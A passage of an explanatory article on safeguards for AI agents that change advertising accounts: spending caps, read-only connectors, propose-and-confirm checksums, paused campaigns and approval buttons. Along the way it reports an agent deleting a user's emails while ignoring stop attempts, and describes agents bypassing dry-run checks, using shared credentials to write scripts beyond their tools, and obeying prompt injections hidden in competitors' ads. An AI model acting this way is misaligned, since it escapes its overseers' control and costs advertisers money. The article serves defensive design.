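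AdExchanger argues that hardly anyone would have been hurt if the budgets had failed and the cost caps had held. That is probably right, but it also means that the cost caps were almost the only effective limit on spending. Once they failed, the budget permitted most of the loss because the advertiser had set it at a figure he never expected to reach.

### A bound on the loss

A simple formula gives the most an advertiser can lose to a fault like this:

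*L* ≤ min(*H*, *r* × *t*)

Here *H* is the hard limit, the most the platform can charge before it has to stop, including any permitted overspending. The excess spending rate *r* is the hourly spending above normal, and *t* is the time it takes someone to notice the fault and stop it. The formula treats all the excess as wasted. A daily limit resets at midnight, so a fault that starts at 11 p.m. can use up two days' limits.

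Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024) gives a realistic rate. Ashvin Melwani, the marketing chief of the supplement brand Obvi, said that a Meta campaign that usually spent about $280 an hour had spent $6,000 in a single hour, so *r*, the excess spending per hour, is $5,720. Suppose a fault continues at that rate until someone stops it. A fault that began at 1 a.m. would run until 9 a.m., while during working hours someone would notice it after 45 minutes and take another 15 to stop it.

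| Safeguard | Most lost at night | Most lost in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $67,200, ten times normal daily spending | $45,760 | $5,720 |
| Limit of $10,000, about 1.5 times normal | $10,000 | $5,720 |
| Limit of $10,000, plus an automatic stop within 15 minutes | $1,430 | $1,430 |

Only the smaller of the two terms matters. Cutting the limit from 20 times normal spending to 10 times would save nothing in either case, because someone would stop the fault before it reached the limit. The $10,000 limit helps a great deal, but only at night. Faster detection helps day and night.

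The same calculation works for an agent that adds an extra zero to a budget. It does not count losses from a slightly wrong goal, because *r* is zero when an agent only moves money between campaigns.

### Limits, alarms and stops

A hard limit near expected spending would have prevented most of the damage on April 23. With a daily budget of $5,000, twice his usual spending, the advertiser who lost $60,000 would have lost at most $6,250. However, once a fault has used up the day's budget, the ads stop, and customers who come online in the afternoon don't see them.

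An alarm on the rate of spending can save some of that money. It compares each hour with the same hour on earlier days, so it can go off long before the daily total looks odd. During the fault, Meta said its reports still showed actual spending, so an alarm reading those reports should have worked. It would fail if a fault also corrupted the reports. Triple Whale recommended automatic rules and anomaly detection after the fault. It sells both, but its figures support the advice because they show that spending rose while clicks did not, whereas a real surge in demand should raise both.

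The alarm also has to wake someone or pause the campaigns automatically. An AI agent could do this well, since it can check an account at any hour.

Advertisers usually stop a campaign by pausing it on the platform, but this may not work if the platform itself has failed. During an outage on June 12, 2026, Facebook logged users out of their accounts, and Meta acknowledged that some advertisers might have trouble editing ads. Tech Times' *Facebook Down for 100,000-Plus Users* (2026) notes that advertisers had seen campaigns keep spending during earlier outages. Someone who noticed a fault within a minute might still be unable to pause the campaign.

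Software outside the platform can provide a partly independent way to stop spending. In March 2022, Facebook's programming interface began returning minimum budgets in an inconsistent format, which led the advertising software ToneDen to set budgets about 100 times too high, the ratio between dollars and cents. ToneDen's *Facebook Overspend Bug Refund Instructions* (2022) explains that its system paused each campaign once the total campaign budget was gone. This capped the loss, but only after campaigns had spent money meant to last much longer. An outside pause also works only if the platform accepts it. A spending limit on the payment card avoids that dependence, although a declined card may leave the advertiser owing money for ads that have already run.

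A stop command to an AI agent has a similar weakness, because it works only if the agent obeys. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, and ignored her attempts to stop it remotely. She had to intervene physically, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The owner of an advertising account can instead revoke the connector's authorization. This prevents further changes, but the campaigns keep running on the budgets the agent last set, so someone must also pause them.

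### What a tight limit costs

Tight limits also cut off profitable surges. The clothes seller usually spends $50 to $150 on a Sunday, but a few times she spent more than $5,000 in a day and sold a lot of expensive goods because influencers or a popular story had mentioned her clothes. A $300 limit would have stopped her ads early on those days.

Suppose a $5,000 surge earns her $2,500 in profit after paying for the ads. Her $12,500 loss would then equal the profit from five surges. If she has one surge a year, the high limit pays off on average only if such faults happen less than once every five years. Even then, a small business may not have the cash to survive a loss that size, and she was drawing on a line of credit to cover the shortfall.

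A low limit that someone can raise in a few minutes avoids much of this conflict. The advertiser's software could also raise it automatically while sales in the shop's own records keep pace with spending. On April 23 sales did not keep pace, so the limit would not have changed. This rule would be too cautious for products that people buy days after clicking, and advertisers of those products would have to accept either some lost sales or a larger possible loss.

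### Advantage+ and later faults

In 2024, advertisers made similar complaints about Advantage+ shopping campaigns, in which Meta's automation handles most of the targeting. RC Williams, who co-founded a marketing agency in Philadelphia, found on February 14 that Meta had spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets within a couple of hours. The price per thousand impressions had risen from under $28 to about $250, and the ads earned almost nothing, according to The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024).

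Spending stayed within every daily budget in that first incident, so a daily limit would not have stopped it. An alarm on the rate of spending should have gone off, because 75% of a day's money in two hours is nine times an even pace. Williams said the campaigns overspent repeatedly in the following weeks and exceeded their cost caps. In April his agency went back to setting up campaigns by hand, which took perhaps 10 to 20 minutes longer.

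Meta acknowledged a bug on February 14. It later told The Verge that it had fixed "a few technical issues" and that the system worked as expected for the vast majority of advertisers. The second claim could be true, because the complaints come from people with bad experiences and don't show how many accounts had no trouble. When six ad buyers described further problems to Marketing Brew that September, Meta denied that bugs had become more common.

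A fault more like the one in 2023 appeared in late 2025. Advertisers told AdExchanger that Meta was spending entire daily budgets, and sometimes 150% of them, in the first hour of the day, often between 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025) describes these problems as scattered across accounts. When money is spent that quickly, a person who checks at breakfast is too late, and only a low spending limit or an automatic stop can reduce the loss.

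No spending fault on the scale of April 2023 seems to have occurred in 2026. But a different control failed that autumn, when Meta's AI tools put discount offers into ads even though advertisers had turned promotions off, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*. A shop could lose money by honouring such an offer while its advertising bill looked normal.

### Getting the money back

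On the day of the fault, Meta said only that it was investigating "the possibility of refunds". On May 2 it announced that "some ad accounts will be getting compensation". Six agency executives told AdExchanger that advertisers should expect to get back half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as credits for more Meta ads. Meta did not alert every affected account, so an advertiser had to discover the loss and then prove it by documenting weeks of normal spending. The clothes seller sent in little more than her total, and Meta rejected the claim.

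Meta began issuing refunds on May 12, but the amounts were inconsistent, and many smaller advertisers were still waiting later that month, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. AdExchanger's 2024 opinion column *There’s A Lot Wrong With Google’s And Meta’s Non-Transparent ‘Refund’ Practices* adds that after three weeks of pressure, Meta agreed to refund all accounts without requiring individual reports.

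That concession applied only to the one fault. Williams waited almost a month for his refund in 2024. In late 2025, advertisers found refunds nearly impossible to get because Meta had shown their ads, even though it had chosen the audience badly. Google has handled at least one smaller fault more simply. When an error in its automated bidding raised spending on Shopping ads, Google fixed the error within hours and credited affected accounts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Issued Credits For Shopping Ads CPC Bug*.

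## Google's connector and the separation of reading from writing

Refunds came slowly even when the platform had failed, and an advertiser whose own agent entered a wrong budget would have a weaker claim. Preventing the change is cheaper, and the simplest way is to give the agent no tool that can make it. Google released its official connector, the Google Ads MCP server, without write tools on October 7, 2025, and added the first ones thirteen months later.

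### From two tools to seven

The first version of Google's connector had two read tools, one that listed the accounts a user could open and one that ran queries for campaign data. Rijo reports that Dean Lukies of the Google Ads API team wrote that this initial release "will not make changes to your account". Google later added a third read tool, which describes the available data fields. Google's guide gave the mode as "Read-only (current release)". Vallaeys noticed the words in brackets and predicted in Search Engine Journal in September 2026 that write tools were coming.

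Version 0.0.6, released on November 2, added the write tools. `create_asset` creates parts of ads, such as text, images and sitelinks (the extra links below an ad). `upload_video_asset` uploads a video to YouTube, unlisted by default. `manage_labels` creates, changes and removes labels, and `manage_label_associations` attaches them to or removes them from accounts, campaigns, ad groups and keywords. An agent using the connector still cannot change a campaign, budget, bid or keyword. No later release seems to have appeared by early December.

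None of the four tools spends money directly. A new asset should stay unused until someone links it to a campaign or account, which none of the tools can do. Labels carry more risk because other software may act on them. Suppose an agency runs a nightly script that doubles the budget of every campaign labelled "Black Friday". If an agent attaches this label to 40 campaigns with daily budgets of $100 each, the script's next run adds $4,000 to the account's total daily budget, even though the agent has no tool for changing budgets.

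Google did not announce the release, and the write tools are on by default. Its guide, last updated on October 30, still described the connector as read-only when Rijo wrote about the change on November 9. The guide's installation command fetches the software from its public repository without specifying a version. An agency that approved a read-only connector in the summer could therefore run the same command in November and install one with write tools.

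Users can switch tools off in a configuration file. Glama's *Google Ads MCP Server* reproduces an earlier version of the project's instructions, which explain how the connector finds this file. If a user gives the connector an explicit path and the file is missing, the connector does not start. If the user leaves the file in the folder where the connector runs and somebody later moves it, the connector uses its own default file, which turns every tool on. An explicit path is therefore safer for anyone who relies on the file to keep the connector read-only.

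Other connectors can write only if the user chooses to allow it. Another of Glama's *Google Ads MCP Server* pages describes an unofficial connector with the same name that keeps its write tools off until the user changes a setting. Optimizely's *Google Ads connector tools* documents separate switches for reading and modifying data. An update to a connector like these can still add new write tools, but they should stay off for a user who has never turned writing on.

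### Proposing and confirming

Google's write tools work in two steps, which the project's developers call a propose-and-confirm flow. Suppose a user asks an agent to put the label "Winter" on twelve campaigns. The agent first calls the tool with the label and the list of campaigns, and the connector does a dry run, which checks the request without changing anything. The agent then calls the tool again to confirm the change. A checksum, a short string calculated from the contents of the request, links this confirmation to the proposal. If the request now contains a thirteenth campaign, the checksum no longer matches and the change should not go through.

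The dry-run option in Google's API, `validate_only`, returns only errors, according to Google's reference page. It can catch a campaign that doesn't exist or a value of the wrong type. A valid request returns no results, so a successful dry run doesn't describe what would change. To show a user "budget from $100 to $150", the connector has to look up the old budget and write that line itself.

The checksum guards against a change between the proposal and the confirmation. This is a risk with language models, which still recall numbers incorrectly in Andon Labs' simulated businesses. An agent might propose a budget of $150, do twenty other things, and then confirm $510. A third-party connector, *Google Ads MCP*, protects budget changes against this. Its preview returns a token, and the change the connector later commits is "byte-for-byte what was previewed".

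A weaker design uses only a flag. In the connector described in Glama's *google-ads-mcp-server*, every write call is a dry run unless it includes `confirm=True`, so an agent can't make a live change by omitting a setting. But the flag doesn't record what the agent proposed, so it can't be used to check whether the confirmed request matches the dry run, or whether the agent did a dry run at all.

Even a checksum may not prove that a dry run took place. If a connector calculates it from the request alone, using a formula in its public code, an agent that can run programs could calculate the same string and go straight to the confirmation. A random token that the connector issues and stores after each dry run would prevent this. An agent is unlikely to skip the dry run this way by accident, but agents under pressure to finish a task sometimes look for ways around an obstacle.

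The account can also change between the two calls. Suppose an agent proposes raising a budget from $100 to $150, and a colleague cuts it to $50 before the agent confirms. The request is still for $150, so the checksum matches, but the change now triples the budget. A safer connector would reread the current value just before committing and stop if it had changed.

Neither the dry run nor the checksum tests whether a change is a good idea. If someone mistypes a $100 budget as $1,000, the dry run accepts it because both amounts are valid, and the checksum then ensures that the platform receives exactly $1,000. A budget move based on reported ROAS also passes. One confirmation may cover many changes, because Google's API accepts a list of operations on different parts of an account in a single request.

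The second call is an ordinary tool call, so the agent can make it immediately after the first unless the AI application stops to ask the user. *Google Ads MCP* promises that nothing spends money "until you confirm", but the agent may be the one that confirms. An agent that reviews its own proposal may notice an error message or a wrong name, but it will probably repeat any misunderstanding of what the user wanted. Reserving the confirmation for a person requires a mechanism that the agent cannot operate.

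### What "read-only" can refer to

A connector is read-only in a narrow sense if it offers no write tools. The user's role in the advertising account can also be read-only, and in principle so can the credential, the digital key that the connector presents to Google.

Google's connector uses a credential that permits writing as well as reading. The connector's first version had only read tools, but PyPI's *Google Ads MCP Server (Experimental)* shows that it already required Google's general advertising permission, `adwords`. Google's *AdGroupAdLabelService* requires the same permission to add and remove labels on ads. Google does not seem to offer a read-only permission. Anyone who copies the credential from a read-only installation can therefore do whatever the user's role allows, which may include changing budgets.

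The agent may be able to read the credential. In Google's local setup, the connector's settings point to a credential file on the user's own computer. A coding agent such as Claude Code can read files and run programs on that computer, as far as its permissions allow. Google also recommends pairing the connector with its API Developer Assistant, a plugin that writes code for the Google Ads API, including scripts that change an account. *Google Ads API assistant v4.0 forces existing users to reinstall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant has run inside Claude Code since its rebuild in August. An agent with this setup could write a script that raises a budget and run it with the same credential, even if its connector had only read tools.

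No one seems to have reported an agent doing this to an advertising account. The agent would usually need the user's permission to run the script, but a user who has told it to run code without asking would not see a permission request. Google's API policies limit developers to the uses they described when they applied for access, but this is a promise by the developer and does not block requests that break it.

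A read-only role is a much firmer barrier. Google Ads administrators can let a user view an account without editing it. When the connector runs as a web service with Google sign-in, every tool request runs as the person who signed in. Google's servers should then reject any change from a read-only user, whether it comes from a connector or a script. In Search Engine Journal, Vallaeys recommends creating a separate login for the agent with fewer accounts or tighter permissions. The connector can also use a service account, which identifies software instead of a person. PPC Land suggested this option at launch for organisations worried about exposing their data.

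| Where the limit sits | What enforces it | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The connector | A script, another connector, or an update that adds write tools |
| User's role | Google's servers | Another login with a wider role |
| Credential | Nothing at present | The `adwords` permission already covers writing |

The role's one serious drawback is that it is coarse. An advertiser who wants an agent to manage labels has to give the agent's login a role that can edit the whole account, including budgets. Only the connector's tool list then limits the agent to labels. A business that just wants reports should use a read-only role, because it loses only the convenience of a single login.

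### Rules in the prompt and rules in the connector

An advertiser who gives an agent write access could put a limit in the prompt, such as "Don't spend more than $500." Vallaeys calls this "a suggestion, not a control" in Search Engine Journal. A language model processes the limit as text along with everything else in its context, and may not follow it. If the limit is in the connector's code instead, the code checks the agent's requested budget against it and blocks a request for $5,000 before it reaches Google.

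The difference matters more as an agent makes more changes. Suppose a model follows the limit in its prompt 999 times out of 1,000 and makes 200 budget changes a month. If lapses are independent, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of breaking the limit at least once in a given month. A correctly written check in the connector has no such failure rate. Better models will make lapses rarer, but an agency with a hundred clients also makes far more changes.

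Vallaeys's company, Optmyzr, sells a connector, so he gains if advertisers believe that safety belongs in the connector. But readers can judge his argument without trusting him, because a model may ignore an instruction, whereas code that compares two numbers works the same way every time. He also gives advice that does little for his sales, telling readers to spend a few weeks with read access only and calling Google's connector a reasonable place to start. When he wrote the article, Optmyzr's tools for building automation rules could only suggest changes, and the company was still working on a way for agents to apply them.

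A connector controls only the requests that pass through it, though, so requests sent through a second connector or a script bypass its rules. It can check a number or an account name, but it can't check an instruction like "move budget to what works", because "works" could mean different things. In a prompt, the advertiser can at least tell the agent to ask about profit margins or to distrust recent sales figures. Advertisers have good reason to use both prompts and connectors, and to put any rule that must not be broken in the connector.

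Vallaeys also suggests asking the agent to list what a connector can do before trusting it. This is a quick way to find unexpected tools, but the list depends on how the agent reads the connector's own descriptions, and it goes out of date. For example, an agent using Google's connector in September would have correctly listed three read tools.

### Why a label is not enforcement

A connector's maker can label an MCP tool with `readOnlyHint` if it changes nothing, or with `destructiveHint` if it may overwrite or delete things as well as add them. If the maker leaves these labels out, the standard's defaults mean that an application should assume the tool can add, overwrite or delete things.

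The protocol does not check these labels against what the code does, so a label can be wrong from the start or become wrong when an update changes the code. When users add a connector to Claude, Anthropic warns them that it "cannot verify" that the developer's tools will work as intended or stay the same (quoted in Search Engine Journal). Bhavin M. (2026) writes in *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* that MCP is a connection standard and that safety depends on the connector, the AI application and the permissions behind them.

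Accurate tool labels can also mislead in advertising, because they describe what happens to existing data, while advertisers mostly care about money. A tool that creates a campaign that immediately spends $1,000 a day only adds something to the account, so its developer can honestly mark it as non-destructive. A tool that removes an unused label from the account counts as destructive because it deletes something. An application that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would ask before removing the unused label but not before creating the campaign.

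AdLoop, a third-party connector for Google Ads, labels the tool that applies changes "Destructive", but an application may ignore the label. kLOsk's *confirm_and_apply* also documents a setting that the connector itself enforces. When the setting is on, the connector returns only dry-run results, even if the agent requests live changes.

### The case for staying read-only

Some advertisers may decide that it is safest not to give an agent write tools. Digital Applied's *Google Ads MCP Server Setup for Claude and Gemini* (2026) argued, before Google added write tools, that the connector's inability to change anything was "the safety model", and that changes belonged in a separate workflow. This is a good argument, because a connector with no write tools needs no checksum and produces no changes that someone could approve by mistake. Bhavin M. distinguishes the two kinds of access by calling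 read access "a convenience" and write access "a delegation."

Much of an agent's value also comes from reading. It can compare hundreds of campaigns in a minute, find the ones losing money and suggest fixes. A wrong answer loses no money until somebody acts on it. Having a person make each change also slows the pursuit of a wrong goal, because a person moving budget by hand is more likely than an agent to stop after one move and wait for results. In the earlier example of five moves, stopping to wait kept the loss much smaller.

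With a read-only connector, people have to enter the agent's changes into the account themselves. Adspirer, which sells a connector with write tools, complains that users of Google's read-only version had to go back to Google's interface for every change. Horwitz (2026), in *Google Ads MCP Is Read-Only*, cites the same limitation as a reason to use the connector that his company, Synter, sells. Both companies profit from the complaint, but copying by hand does cause errors. If a person mistypes one number in 200, entering 400 new bids produces about two wrong ones. A connector that commits exactly what the user previewed would avoid these errors.

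The copying may not involve much judgement either. Someone who has entered thirty of an agent's recommendations without finding a problem will probably enter the thirty-first without thinking about it. The agent is then making the decisions, and the person is only entering them, more slowly than a connector would and with occasional mistakes. Read-only access keeps its advantage only if the person still considers whether each change makes sense, or if the delay gives the business time to notice bad results.

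One compromise is for the agent to produce a file that a person checks and uploads. Anthropic's growth marketing team uses Claude Code this way (Anthropic, 2026). Austin Lau, a marketer who had never written code, built a workflow for Google's responsive search ads, which combine several headlines and descriptions. When he types a command, Claude Code asks for campaign data, existing text and keywords. It checks these against instructions on Anthropic's tone, the accuracy of product claims and Google's recommended practices. Lau then revises the suggestions with Claude over several rounds. The workflow produces a spreadsheet file with 15 headlines and 4 descriptions for each ad, which a person reviews before it goes into Google Ads.

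The agent doesn't need write access to the account in this workflow. It has no tool for uploading, so a person has to upload the file. The file also does part of the job of a checksum, because the person uploads the same text they reviewed, provided nobody regenerates the file in between.

The weak point is the time a proper review takes. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, says that creating an ad now takes 30 seconds instead of 30 minutes. At that speed, Claude could produce 20 ads in 10 minutes, with 380 headlines and descriptions in total. Reading each one for five seconds would take almost 32 minutes, about three times as long as producing the ads. Before, writing the same 20 ads took 10 hours, and the writer read every line while writing it. Anthropic doesn't report how long the manual review takes or how many errors it catches.

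A hurried review may be acceptable for ad text, because a clumsy headline usually does little harm and Google checks ads against its own policies. But the same kind of file can hold budgets and bids, and a single upload can apply hundreds of them. An agent that only produces files could still add an extra zero to one of those numbers, and the person who uploads the file would put the agent's error into effect.

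## Meta's and X's connectors and campaigns created paused

Meta and X let agents change advertising accounts directly, with no file for a person to check and upload. Their main safeguard is that a campaign an agent creates starts paused and can't spend money until a person or an agent activates it.

### What starts paused

In April 2026, Meta launched two ways for agents to make changes in an ad account. One is an MCP server that works inside AI applications. Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* counted 29 tools in it about a week after launch. The other is a command-line tool, which people, scripts and agents control with typed commands. Meta's *Ads CLI* lists AI agents among its intended users. On July 16, Meta opened the MCP server, which had worked only through Meta's own connectors, to any developer with a Meta app, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens ads MCP to any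 app cutting integration code to zero* (2026).

X followed on August 24 with a connector that had 23 tools, ten of which can make changes (Rijo, 2026, *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*). The ten write tools X listed can create, update and activate campaigns and line items (X's name for the groups inside a campaign), change targeting, and create or promote posts. The connector has since grown to 74 tools, which also cover audiences, media files and website tracking.

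X states that campaigns and line items are "always created PAUSED" and documents no way to override this. Meta's *Ad creation and management* describes the same behaviour for campaigns, ad sets and ads in the MCP server. Meta's command-line tool also creates all three paused by default, but the *Command Reference* shows that the agent can add `--status ACTIVE` when it creates them. The agent can therefore build a live campaign without a separate activation step.

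X also says that "every write starts paused", which is overstated because its tools for updating line items and changing their targeting work on line items that may already be running. It is less clear whether Meta's tool for turning an Instagram post into an ad creates the ad paused. Meta writes in the introduction to its page that write tools create things paused, but it labels only the three main creation tools "paused", not this one. An advertiser could test this safely by boosting a post with a budget of a few dollars.

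### Reviewing a draft

A paused campaign is good to review because it is the actual campaign, whereas a dry run may return only errors and a chat summary contains only what the agent or connector put there. A reviewer can open the paused campaign in Ads Manager, Meta's ordinary interface, and inspect its budget, audience, schedule and ads. The budget appears as $100.00 instead of the 10,000 cents the agent sent, which makes a unit error easier to spot. The campaign spends nothing while paused, so the reviewer can look at it tomorrow or ask a colleague.

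In *Introducing Ads CLI*, Meta's launch post for the command-line tool, Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues (2026) build a campaign called "Summer Sale" with sales as its objective, but set its ad set to optimise for link clicks. Meta would then look for people who are likely to click, many of whom may never buy anything. A dry run would probably miss this mismatch, but a reviewer who opens the draft can see it. It is best to correct it then, because Meta locks the optimisation goal once the ads have run. The reviewer can also check whether the agent used the tool's option to optimise for incremental conversions, which are much closer than credited sales to what eBay measured.

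The reviewer also has to check the ad sets and ads inside a campaign. Meta gives each campaign, ad set and ad its own status, and a paused campaign stops everything inside it, including ad sets and ads marked active. Meta's *Tutorials and Recipes* therefore uses three commands to start one ad, one for each level. Suppose an agent builds a paused campaign with ten ad sets at $100 a day each and marks eight of them, with their ads, as active. A single command to activate the campaign then starts $800 a day of spending, even if the reviewer looked at only one ad set.

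A paused campaign can also change after a person reviews it. An agent can edit it with the same tool it uses on running campaigns, so a person might check a $100 budget on Monday and activate a $1,000 budget on Tuesday. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, argues that an approval should cover the actual configuration and that the system should request approval again after any material change. Neither Meta nor X describes such a check for its paused campaigns. The simplest precaution is to reread the budget and goal immediately before activating the campaign.

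### Three requests and their gates

Suppose a user asks an agent to do three things: create a campaign with a budget of $100 a day, raise a running campaign from $100 to $1,000 a day, and activate a draft from yesterday. The paused status stops only the new campaign from spending. The table shows the gates that Meta and X document for each request. An AI application may add its own gate by asking the user before any tool call.

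| Connector | Create a $100-a-day campaign | Raise a running campaign to $1,000 a day | Activate yesterday's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's MCP server | Meta keeps it paused | None, unless the advertiser has set a rule for the account | Meta expects the AI application to ask |
| Meta's command-line tool | Paused, unless the agent chooses active | None | None |
| X's MCP server | X keeps it paused | None | None |

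A mistake in the new campaign would also cost much less than one in the budget increase, because the campaign's budget is a tenth of the size. An agent makes the increase through `ads_update_entity` on Meta's MCP server, an update command in the command-line tool, or `update_line_item` on X. The platform does not hold back the change, because the campaign is already active.

An agent that manages an established account may spend most of its time on changes like this. The five budget moves in the earlier example involved no new campaigns or activations, so the paused status would not have stopped any of them.

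Some edits can be made as drafts instead. Jon Loomer Digital gives the example of asking Claude to duplicate the best-performing ad set with three new versions of the ad, all paused for review. The original keeps running unchanged until a person activates the copy. This works well for new text and images but badly for budget changes, because the platform would probably have to relearn which bids work for the copy, and if nobody pauses the original, the two together have a budget of $1,100 a day.

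### Who can activate a campaign

Both platforms create campaigns paused by default, so a new campaign can't spend money until it is activated. Meta's documentation for the MCP server relies on the AI application to check with the user: "your AI client asks for confirmation before activation". That may be true of the applications Meta has tested, but any developer can now connect an application to the server. Meta's *Get started* also includes a command for sending the server requests from a terminal, with no AI application involved. An advertiser who relies on the confirmation should first try to activate a tiny campaign and see whether a confirmation request appears.

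The command-line tool has no such confirmation. Its reference lists no prompt before it activates a campaign, which starts spending. The tool does ask before it deletes a campaign, which stops spending, but an agent can skip that prompt by adding `--force`. Holstein and colleagues present this as a feature because they designed the tool to run unattended. That suits a tested script, but an agent chooses its own commands and may choose different ones each time.

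X's own list of ten write tools includes `activate_campaign` and `activate_line_item`, which doesn't support Rijo's description of the design as keeping activation "behind a deliberate human step". If a user types "create a $100-a-day campaign and start it", the agent can find a payment source, create the campaign and line item, add the targeting and a post, and then activate both levels, so the draft might exist for only a few seconds. Brinsa's first test for an approval step is whether a campaign can go live before the human approves it, and on X it can unless the AI application prevents it.

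X makes it fairly easy to prevent an agent from activating line items. According to X's documentation, `activate_line_item` is the only way to make a paused line item eligible to spend again. If the AI application lets users block individual tools, an advertiser can block this one and leave activation to a person while the agent keeps preparing drafts. On Meta, an advertiser who blocks `ads_activate_entity` should also check whether the general update tool can change a status, because Meta's tool list doesn't specify this.

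Blocking the update tools too would prevent the $1,000 budget, but on X an agent also needs those tools to pause a campaign or line item. Without them, an agent that noticed a fault like Meta's in April 2023 at 3 a.m. could raise an alarm but couldn't stop the spending. It would be better to let the agent pause anything and lower any budget, but require it to ask a person before raising one. That requires checking the values in each request, which a simple list of allowed tools can't do.

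### Permission inherited from the user

An agent connected to Meta or X has the same rights as the person who connected it. On X, it can see only the advertising accounts that this person can open. The person can limit the agent's access further by choosing scopes, the categories of access that a connection requests. Without the `ads.write` scope, X rejects every write call, even if the agent can see the tool. This is a stronger restriction than a read-only tool list, and Google does not seem to offer an equivalent.

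But X has one scope for all changes to campaigns, so a user can't let an agent create drafts without also letting it activate them. By default, Claude Code requests whatever scopes X's server advertises, so a user who wants a read-only agent has to edit a settings file first.

Meta's connector initially gave users less choice. During setup, users choose which business portfolios to connect, which hold a company's advertising accounts and other assets. Jon Loomer Digital's *AI Connectors Might Put Your Clients at Risk*, written a few weeks after the April launch, warned that users could not choose individual accounts within a portfolio. An agency that wanted Claude's help with one of its 30 clients might expose the other 29. The only protection was to tell Claude which accounts to leave alone.

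Meta has since fixed the more dangerous half of this problem. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) describes rules that set what an agent can do in each account. The agency could now keep 29 accounts read-only and require approval for changes in the thirtieth. Advertisers first had to set these rules one account at a time, but a September update lets developers set them for many accounts at once through Meta's programming interface, as long as the accounts already have access to the feature. The announcement gives read-only access as an example but doesn't mention hiding an account completely, so the agent may still be able to read the other clients' results. It also doesn't explain who approves changes or where.

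The rules govern the MCP server, but the command-line tool sends its requests with the credential of a "system user", an identity that a business creates for software. An agent with access to both could probably use the command-line tool to make a change that the rules block on the MCP server. Software can also now set the rules, so an agent that can run programs might be able to loosen them if it obtains a sufficiently powerful credential. The agency should keep the credential that manages the rules where the agent can't read it.

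Inherited permission matters most when someone other than the user influences the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Meta warns that the agent can then call anything its scopes allow, and advises against giving write access to agents that process untrusted text. That advice is hard to follow with Meta's own advertising connector, because one of its tools searches the public Ad Library, which contains ads written by other companies, and the same connection may also allow budget changes. It is safer to research competitors with a read-only agent and make changes with another agent that never sees the competitors' text.

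Snap says that an administrator has to approve each agent for an organisation on Snapchat, and each member then authorises their own access. This should stop an employee from connecting an unfamiliar agent to client accounts on their own, but the approval doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards.

### Supermetrics and the other platforms

A company that advertises on several platforms may prefer a single connector to a separate one for each. On November 3, Supermetrics, a marketing data company, added the ability to change campaigns to its Claude connector. The first version covered Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, LinkedIn and Snapchat (Rijo, 2026, *Supermetrics lets Claude build ad campaigns on 6 platforms, paused by default*). A week later the company launched Campaign Manager, which adds ChatGPT ads (Rijo, 2026, *Supermetrics AI campaign tool gains ChatGPT Ads, its 7th ad platform*).

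Supermetrics says that more than 6,000 customers have used its Claude connector since February and that active users have grown by an average of 250% a month. At a steady 250% a month, one user in February would become about 22,500 by October, so a few very large early increases probably account for much of the average. Neither figure measures how many customers let Claude change campaigns. For most of the period, Supermetrics promoted the connector mainly for analysis.

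Supermetrics' safeguards cover more than Meta's and X's defaults do. New campaigns start paused, and nobody can change an account through the connector until the customer turns on write access for that account. Customers can also choose which changes need approval and limit the size of budget changes. In the three-request example, a 20% limit would block the increase from $100 to $1,000, and the customer could require approval for the activation. These safeguards apply only to changes made through Supermetrics, so an agent that is also connected to Meta's own server could change the same budget without them.

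These tools are convenient because they do more in each request. Premier Cru, a six-person wine agency, says that building a Google Search campaign took two hours in a single chat instead of 14. Supermetrics lets a user change budgets and statuses on several platforms with one request. A person approving such a request may have to check a dozen changes, and the platforms differ in how far they let spending exceed a daily budget.

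Other large platforms have been more cautious, at least at first. Rijo reports that Amazon, like Google, launched its connector read-only, and PPC Land dates Amazon's closed beta to November 2025. Microsoft also started with read-only access. Bhavin M. reports that TikTok has an official connector too, and notes that what these connectors can do is changing quickly. Advertisers can get around a platform's limits by using a third-party connector, as Supermetrics' customers now can on Microsoft.

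Supermetrics applies changes after what it calls "a simple in-chat approval". The user and the agent both write in that chat, so the value of the approval depends on whether the software can tell the user's answer from the agent's.

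## AdLoop and an approval the agent cannot give itself

When a user approves a change by typing "yes" in a chat, the AI model reads the answer and then calls the connector, which can't verify that the user agreed. AdLoop, an open-source connector for Google Ads and Reddit Ads, moves the approval out of the conversation. It shows each change on a card with an Apply button, and according to AdLoop's documentation, "the AI cannot press it".

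AdLoop is free to run on one's own computer. The developer also sells a hosted version, AdLoop Cloud, which has a free plan and charges for more accounts and higher volume. Almost everything known about the safeguards comes from the developer, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of the card. Glama, a directory of connectors, automatically grades AdLoop 3.6 out of 5, but only 1 out of 5 for its number of tools, which has reached 153. These grades measure how well the tools are designed and described, not whether the safeguards work.

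### One budget change from draft to log

For example, a shop owner working in Claude might ask the agent to raise the daily budget for winter boot ads from $30 to $45. The agent calls `update_campaign`, which changes nothing yet. AdLoop checks the new amount against the owner's spending limit and returns a preview with an ID for the planned change. The preview shows the current budget and names any other campaigns that share it.

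In Claude, the preview appears as a card with two buttons, Test run and Apply. Test run sends the exact change to Google as a dry run, so the owner can see whether Google would reject it. When the owner clicks Apply, AdLoop sends the real request, Google sets the budget to $45, and the card shows the result in the chat.

AdLoop logs every operation, including dry runs. In the self-hosted version, the log is an ordinary file on the user's computer. It is useful for finding out what happened but is weak evidence in a dispute, because anyone who can edit files on that computer can change it.

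By default, a self-hosted installation of AdLoop forces every request to be a dry run, so a cautious owner can watch what the agent proposes before any of it can cost money.

### When the agent tries to apply the change

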